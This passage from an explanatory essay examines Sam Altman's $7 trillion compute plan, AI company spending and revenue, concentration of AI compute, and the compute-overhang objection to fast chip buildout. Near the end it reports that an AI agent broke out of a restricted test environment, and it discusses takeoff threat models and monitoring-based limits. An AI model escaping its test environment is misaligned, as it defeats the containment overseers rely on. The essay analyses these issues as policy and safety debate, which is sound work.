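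The figure is much more accurate as a total for everyone's spending over many years, which is also the reading that the evidence from 2024 best supports. McKinsey estimates that the industry will spend nearly $7 trillion by 2030. TrendForce's forecast stops at 2027, but spending would only have to stay at that year's level for the total to be similar. Altman was closer than Huang to the amount companies would want to spend. Most of the $7 trillion is still a forecast, though, and companies may never earn back what they spend.

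### Who will pay for it

On 16 November 2026 Altman gave chipmakers a warning similar to TSMC's reply to him two years earlier. He said that many companies were now making chips, and that many of them expected to sell most of their output to OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others. He said they were all talking to the same suppliers, "assuming that we're going to buy all of their chips" (Duprey, 2026, *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors*). If five chipmakers each plan for the same order, four will have built too much.

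Altman still expected demand for compute to keep growing in the long run, but he worried that supply and demand might not match over shorter periods. He also had something to gain from the warning, since a buyer with its own chip can bargain harder when suppliers fear a glut. But the risk is real. Nvidia expects about a quarter of its business next year to come from AI developers that it supports financially, so it would lose both sales and investments if they ran short of money.

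The evidence on shortages is mixed. In September a person familiar with OpenAI's figures said the company was still very short of compute, and Huang had recently said supply could meet only about 70 per cent of demand, according to 鲍 and 张. By early December The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) appeared beneath a headline about unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates.

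OpenAI's revenue has grown quickly, but not as quickly as the company planned. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50 per cent more than in the second, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. But its annualised revenue, an estimate of a year's income based on a shorter period, was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and some 20 per cent below its internal target, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. OpenAI's calculation includes a projection of how much customers will use its products, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, so the $50 billion may be too high.

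OpenAI's plans need far more than that. It forecasts $105 billion of revenue in 2027, three times this year's, and $350 billion in 2030. Even if it meets those targets, it expects to burn $278 billion between 2026 and 2030. It has about $130 billion on its balance sheet, so after this year's $45 billion it would still need roughly $100 billion more. It is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round.

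Two flat months are not much evidence about a plan that runs to 2030, and OpenAI says its revenue from business customers doubled in the third quarter. Its trouble also comes partly from losing customers to competitors. Anthropic has higher revenue, and its operating loss last quarter was $567 million, compared with OpenAI's $13.5 billion. Anthropic has also just completed the largest stock market flotation in history. The demand Altman predicted in 2024 seems to exist, but OpenAI has yet to show that it can win enough customers to pay for the compute it has promised to buy.

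## The figure as a sign of who would control computing power

Most of the compute that OpenAI has promised to pay for will belong to other companies, because OpenAI rents nearly all the chips it uses. A company's spending is therefore a poor guide to how much of the world's AI hardware it controls. The $7 trillion figure is also a poor guide to control, though some people took it as a sign that Altman wanted to control the supply of compute himself.

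"Compute concentration" is the degree to which a few companies, people or states own or control the world's AI compute. It depends on shares, so it can rise even while everyone gets more compute. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The research group Epoch AI, which published that estimate, also found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 63 per cent of AI compute in early 2024 and 71 per cent at the end of 2025. At 3.3-fold a year, the total grew about eightfold between those dates, so everyone else ended up with about six times as much compute even though their share fell from 37 to 29 per cent.

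### Who designs, makes, owns and uses the chips

A company can dominate one stage of the supply chain but have little power over the others. Nvidia leads in chip design, and its chips provide more than 60 per cent of AI compute, according to *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026). Google and Amazon designed most of the rest. All three outsource manufacturing, for which TSMC is the largest supplier, so a buyer who switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's may still rely on the same factories.

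Google owns the most AI computing power. At the end of 2025 it had the equivalent of about five million of Nvidia's H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, not counting chips smuggled past American export controls or computers they rent abroad. One estimate put the number of smuggled chips at more than 100,000 in 2024, too few to change China's share much. These comparisons use each chip's top speed on one kind of arithmetic, so they are only a rough guide to how much useful work the chips do.

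Ownership and use differ most for OpenAI and Anthropic. When an AI company rents chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts them as the cloud company's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates instead how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, again in H100 equivalents:

| Developer | Compute used | 90 per cent range | Main owners of the hardware |
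|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). It was probably the largest user, but the estimated ranges for it and Google DeepMind overlap too much to be sure. All five developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest runs smaller companies' models, or systems such as the one that chooses what people see on Instagram.

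A developer that rents computing power depends on its supplier, which may also be a competitor. Google rents chips to Anthropic while training its own models. Anthropic has also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for data centre capacity from Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. A supplier could keep its newest chips for itself or refuse to renew a contract, but it would lose a very large customer, and Anthropic has several suppliers.

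Use of computing power may soon become much more concentrated. Epoch AI gives an example where OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples. They would have about 40 per cent after two and a half years and 80 per cent after five. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects this to happen sooner, with the two companies controlling most of the available AI compute by 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. He reasons that they will be taking half of all new capacity by the end of 2027, and that this half will provide more computing power than everything already installed because new chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation.

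Anthropic's spending is consistent with this. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's compute and infrastructure cost nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year, but its revenue has recently stalled, and a company that can't pay for its share of new chips will lose that share.

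### One builder or many

Scott Alexander read the 2024 plan as an attempt to do centrally what the market would otherwise do in pieces. Under the plan, he wrote in Astral Codex Ten, "One guy builds the chip factories and power plants" and has them ready when he needs to train the next big model. If Altman failed to get the money, Alexander expected the same thing to happen more slowly. Chipmakers would add capacity as demand grew, somebody would eventually risk building a giant power plant, and no person or company would have a monopoly. He preferred the slower path, mainly because it would take decades and give people time to prepare.

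Alexander was right that many companies would build the computing capacity, and none has a monopoly on it. But the buildout has been fast. Capacity that grows 3.3-fold a year grows nearly elevenfold in two years, and the companies building it didn't need Altman to organise them. Alexander got the decentralisation he wanted, but not the extra time, which he cared about most.

"One guy" also exaggerates how much Altman would have controlled. TSMC would have run the new fabs and OpenAI would have been one large customer among others, so the plan would have strengthened TSMC in manufacturing and probably Nvidia in design. OpenAI's power under the plan would have depended on the contracts. A guaranteed first claim on most of the chips would have made OpenAI very powerful even without owning any fabs. If OpenAI had only promised to buy a tenth of the chips, that would mainly have helped the fabs'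 owners borrow.

The UAE's role made American officials wary and raised a similar worry about states. Since Altman preferred to put the fabs in the United States, the issue was mostly what the UAE would get for its money. A foreign investor might ask for a share of the chips or a say in who could buy them. Fabs or data centres in the UAE would have given its government more direct power, since it could cut off their electricity or seize the equipment no matter who owned them. Altman did discuss putting data centres there to use the country's spare electricity.

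Ownership figures are little help with this problem. Epoch AI sorts chips by owner, not location, so an American company's chips in an Abu Dhabi data centre count as American.

### Whether cheap compute would spread control

Altman in effect answers worries about concentration with the abundance he had in mind when he compared his plan to electrification. When chips are scarce, they go to whoever can pay most, and a student or a small company may get none. A much larger supply of chips would lower the price and let more people use them.

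This is a good argument about access, but electricity also shows its limits. Nearly everyone in a rich country can afford electricity, even though hardly anyone owns a power station. Cheap compute could likewise reach billions of people through a handful of companies, which would still decide what the models may do and whom to cut off. Compute is also not yet abundant. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30 per cent that year, though prices were falling by December.

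Altman himself has worried about concentration, as the title of Wheatley's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) indicates. In October he told OpenAI's staff about three proposals for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. In one of the endgames, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", which would be the most extreme form of compute concentration.

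Later that month, Altman told John Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, that he would rather have "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" join society than one AI with a trillion IQ (*Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, on the podcast Cheeky Pint, 2026). According to Parekh's summary in *AI* (2026), Altman reasons that society is robust because many people keep one another in check. He had feared that AI would lead towards one centralised mind, but now thinks teams of AI agents that check and compete with each other are more promising.

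Altman's argument depends on the agents being independent. A trillion copies of one model would make the same mistakes, and if that model had been trained to favour its maker, every copy would too. Different models from several developers would be a better check, though most of them might still run in five companies' data centres. Altman discusses how many AIs there should be but doesn't address how many owners they should have.

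### The jokes about memory chips

At the end of October 2026, Altman set off another round of jokes with a remark about home computers. According to *Sam Altman Is Upset At You For Hoarding RAM* (Moon, 2026), he said in an interview that it was "terrible" for people to tie up a scarce resource by owning a lot of DRAM and hardly using it. DRAM, usually called RAM, is the working memory that computers need to run programs, and AI data centres had helped to make it scarce and expensive.

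Some headlines made it sound as if Altman objected to people having any computer memory. One was Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO says it's 'quite terrible' for your PC to have RAM*, although the full headline also gives his reason, that data centres make better use of it. According to Sozinov's *“Quite terrible”: Sam Altman says PCs waste the world’s limited DRAM supply*, Altman was talking about running AI models at home. In a data centre, the same memory could serve people around the clock.

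The jokes were about ownership. The title of TechRadar's *'He can pry it from my cold, dead hands'* borrows a slogan from American gun owners. Musk's reply, quoted in *'The people deserve to have their RAM too!'* (Moore, 2026), made Altman sound like a ruler confiscating his subjects' property.

Altman was probably right about efficiency. If someone runs a model at home for one hour a day, the model doesn't use the computer's memory for the other 23, while a data centre can serve other people during that time. But people who own the computer can run a model in private, and no company can raise the price, change the model or close their account. Altman had a commercial interest in the comparison, since OpenAI sells AI from data centres. Musk's support for home computers is odd, since his own company built some of the data centres that Anthropic now rents.

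### Compute overhang

Critics of the 2024 plan who worried about AI safety also objected that, no matter who owned the chips, the plan contradicted Altman's own reason for building advanced AI quickly. The journalist Garrison Lovely made this case in Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, published the day after the Journal's report.

Altman had given his reason in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a February 2023 post on OpenAI's blog. He thought a slow "takeoff", the passage from AI at about human level to AI far beyond it, would be safer than a fast one because people would have more time to solve safety problems and adapt. He also thought that reaching human-level AI sooner made a slow takeoff more likely, "due to less of a compute overhang".

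A compute overhang is spare compute that already exists when someone finds a more capable kind of AI. Suppose the first AI able to do a researcher's job needs 1,000 chips to run. A world with one million suitable chips could run at most 1,000 copies, while a world with 20 million could run 20,000 almost immediately. People might then set those 20,000 copies to work on building an even better AI. With fewer chips, progress would be slower because factories would have to make more first. Since chips become cheaper and more plentiful over time, Altman concluded that it was better to reach human-level AI while they were still scarce.

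Lovely accepted for the sake of argument that a slower takeoff is safer and that scarce compute would slow it, but he argued that a huge programme of new fabs would end the scarcity. Even 1 per cent of $7 trillion would nearly double a year's spending on chipmaking equipment. In the example above, Altman wanted to reach human-level AI while the world had one million chips, and then proposed to build the other 19 million as soon as possible.

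Altman made another argument in the 2023 post that might have justified the plan. He wrote that safety and capability research often advance together, and that OpenAI had done its best safety work on its most capable models. Lovely answered that cheaper compute speeds up AI without necessarily helping anyone understand it better. He also doubted Altman's claim that reaching advanced AI sooner would help developers coordinate.

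Alexander made much the same objection. He wrote that if companies always built the best AI that existing chips allowed, AI could advance no faster than the chip supply, which normally grows slowly. In his view, asking for $7 trillion to increase the supply all at once removed that safeguard. He said people who had trusted OpenAI because of the overhang argument were "feeling betrayed", and concluded that the company cared about safety only when it didn't conflict with scaling as fast as possible.

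### Replies to the objection

Some readers replied that Altman's chips would not have created an overhang, which consists of idle chips, because companies would have put each new batch to work on AI immediately. They expected companies to see what the larger models did and fix problems before the next batch arrived. One compared idle chips to a store of explosives and a steady build-up to a fast train. In their view, building chips early makes progress more continuous because the growth comes in many steps before human-level AI instead of in one burst afterwards.

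This is partly right, since people do learn from each generation of models, but chips can be moved from one use to another. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 to serve customers and half for research and training, so it could roughly double its research computing by turning customers away. It would lose a lot of money, but a company that had just found a much more powerful kind of AI might think it worthwhile. Epoch AI also estimates that one million H100 equivalents could handle dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once, and OpenAI already had 1.7 million.

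The time it takes to build a fab also weakens the reply. If a breakthrough came while chips were scarce, investors would rush to fund more fabs, but these would take years to finish, and people could use those years to study the new AI and decide what to do about it. Building the fabs in advance would remove that delay before anyone knew it was needed.

A second reply was that AI chips are specialised for the kinds of model that companies run now, so a radically different AI might not run well on them. This would reduce the danger from a completely new method, but not from a breakthrough that improved today's models. Even if only some of the new chips could run a new method, the world would still have more usable chips than without the plan.

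Others argued that holding back any technology leaves more for a powerful AI to exploit later, so it is safer to advance everything at once. The reply was that if a century of progress in every field happened overnight, the world would have extremely powerful AI the next morning, which would be the fastest takeoff imaginable. Speeding up everything therefore can't always slow takeoff. The effect depends on which shortage is holding AI back, and if it is a shortage of chips, anyone who wants a slow takeoff should not relieve it.

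The objection succeeds against the reason Altman gave in 2023, because he himself said that scarce compute was protective. It is weaker against someone who thinks takeoff will depend mainly on new ideas. Better methods can create an overhang too, since software that needs a tenth of the compute has much the same effect as ten times as many chips.

### Limits on superintelligence

Lovely ended by saying it would be great to hear from Altman if he had changed his mind about compute overhangs. Among Altman's recent proposals, the closest to a reply is OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published on 30 November 2026. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show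 it had enough safeguards before passing each one, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Under the proposal, the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

These principles serve the same purpose as the slow takeoff Altman wanted in 2023, but they rely on rules rather than a shortage of chips. They restrict what models can do but let companies buy as much compute as they like. Neither principle explains why he thought in 2023 that a large stock of chips would be dangerous, then wanted to build dozens of fabs a year later.

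In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) compared the announcement to a headline in the satirical newspaper *The Onion* and wished there were "someone who could do something about it". Altman can slow OpenAI's work, and he and Brockman said the company stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time in September, after an AI agent broke out of a restricted test environment. He can't stop OpenAI's competitors, which is why he and Brockman argue for shared rules. On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, which would directly but briefly slow takeoff.

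Such limits could make the overhang problem worse. If companies stop at an agreed level for two years but keep buying chips, they will have far more compute when the limit rises than when they stopped. Small increases with checks in between would keep that compute from producing a sudden jump, but only if every company complied. Altman and Brockman did not say who would do the checking or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The more chips such a company had, the further ahead it could get before anyone stopped it.
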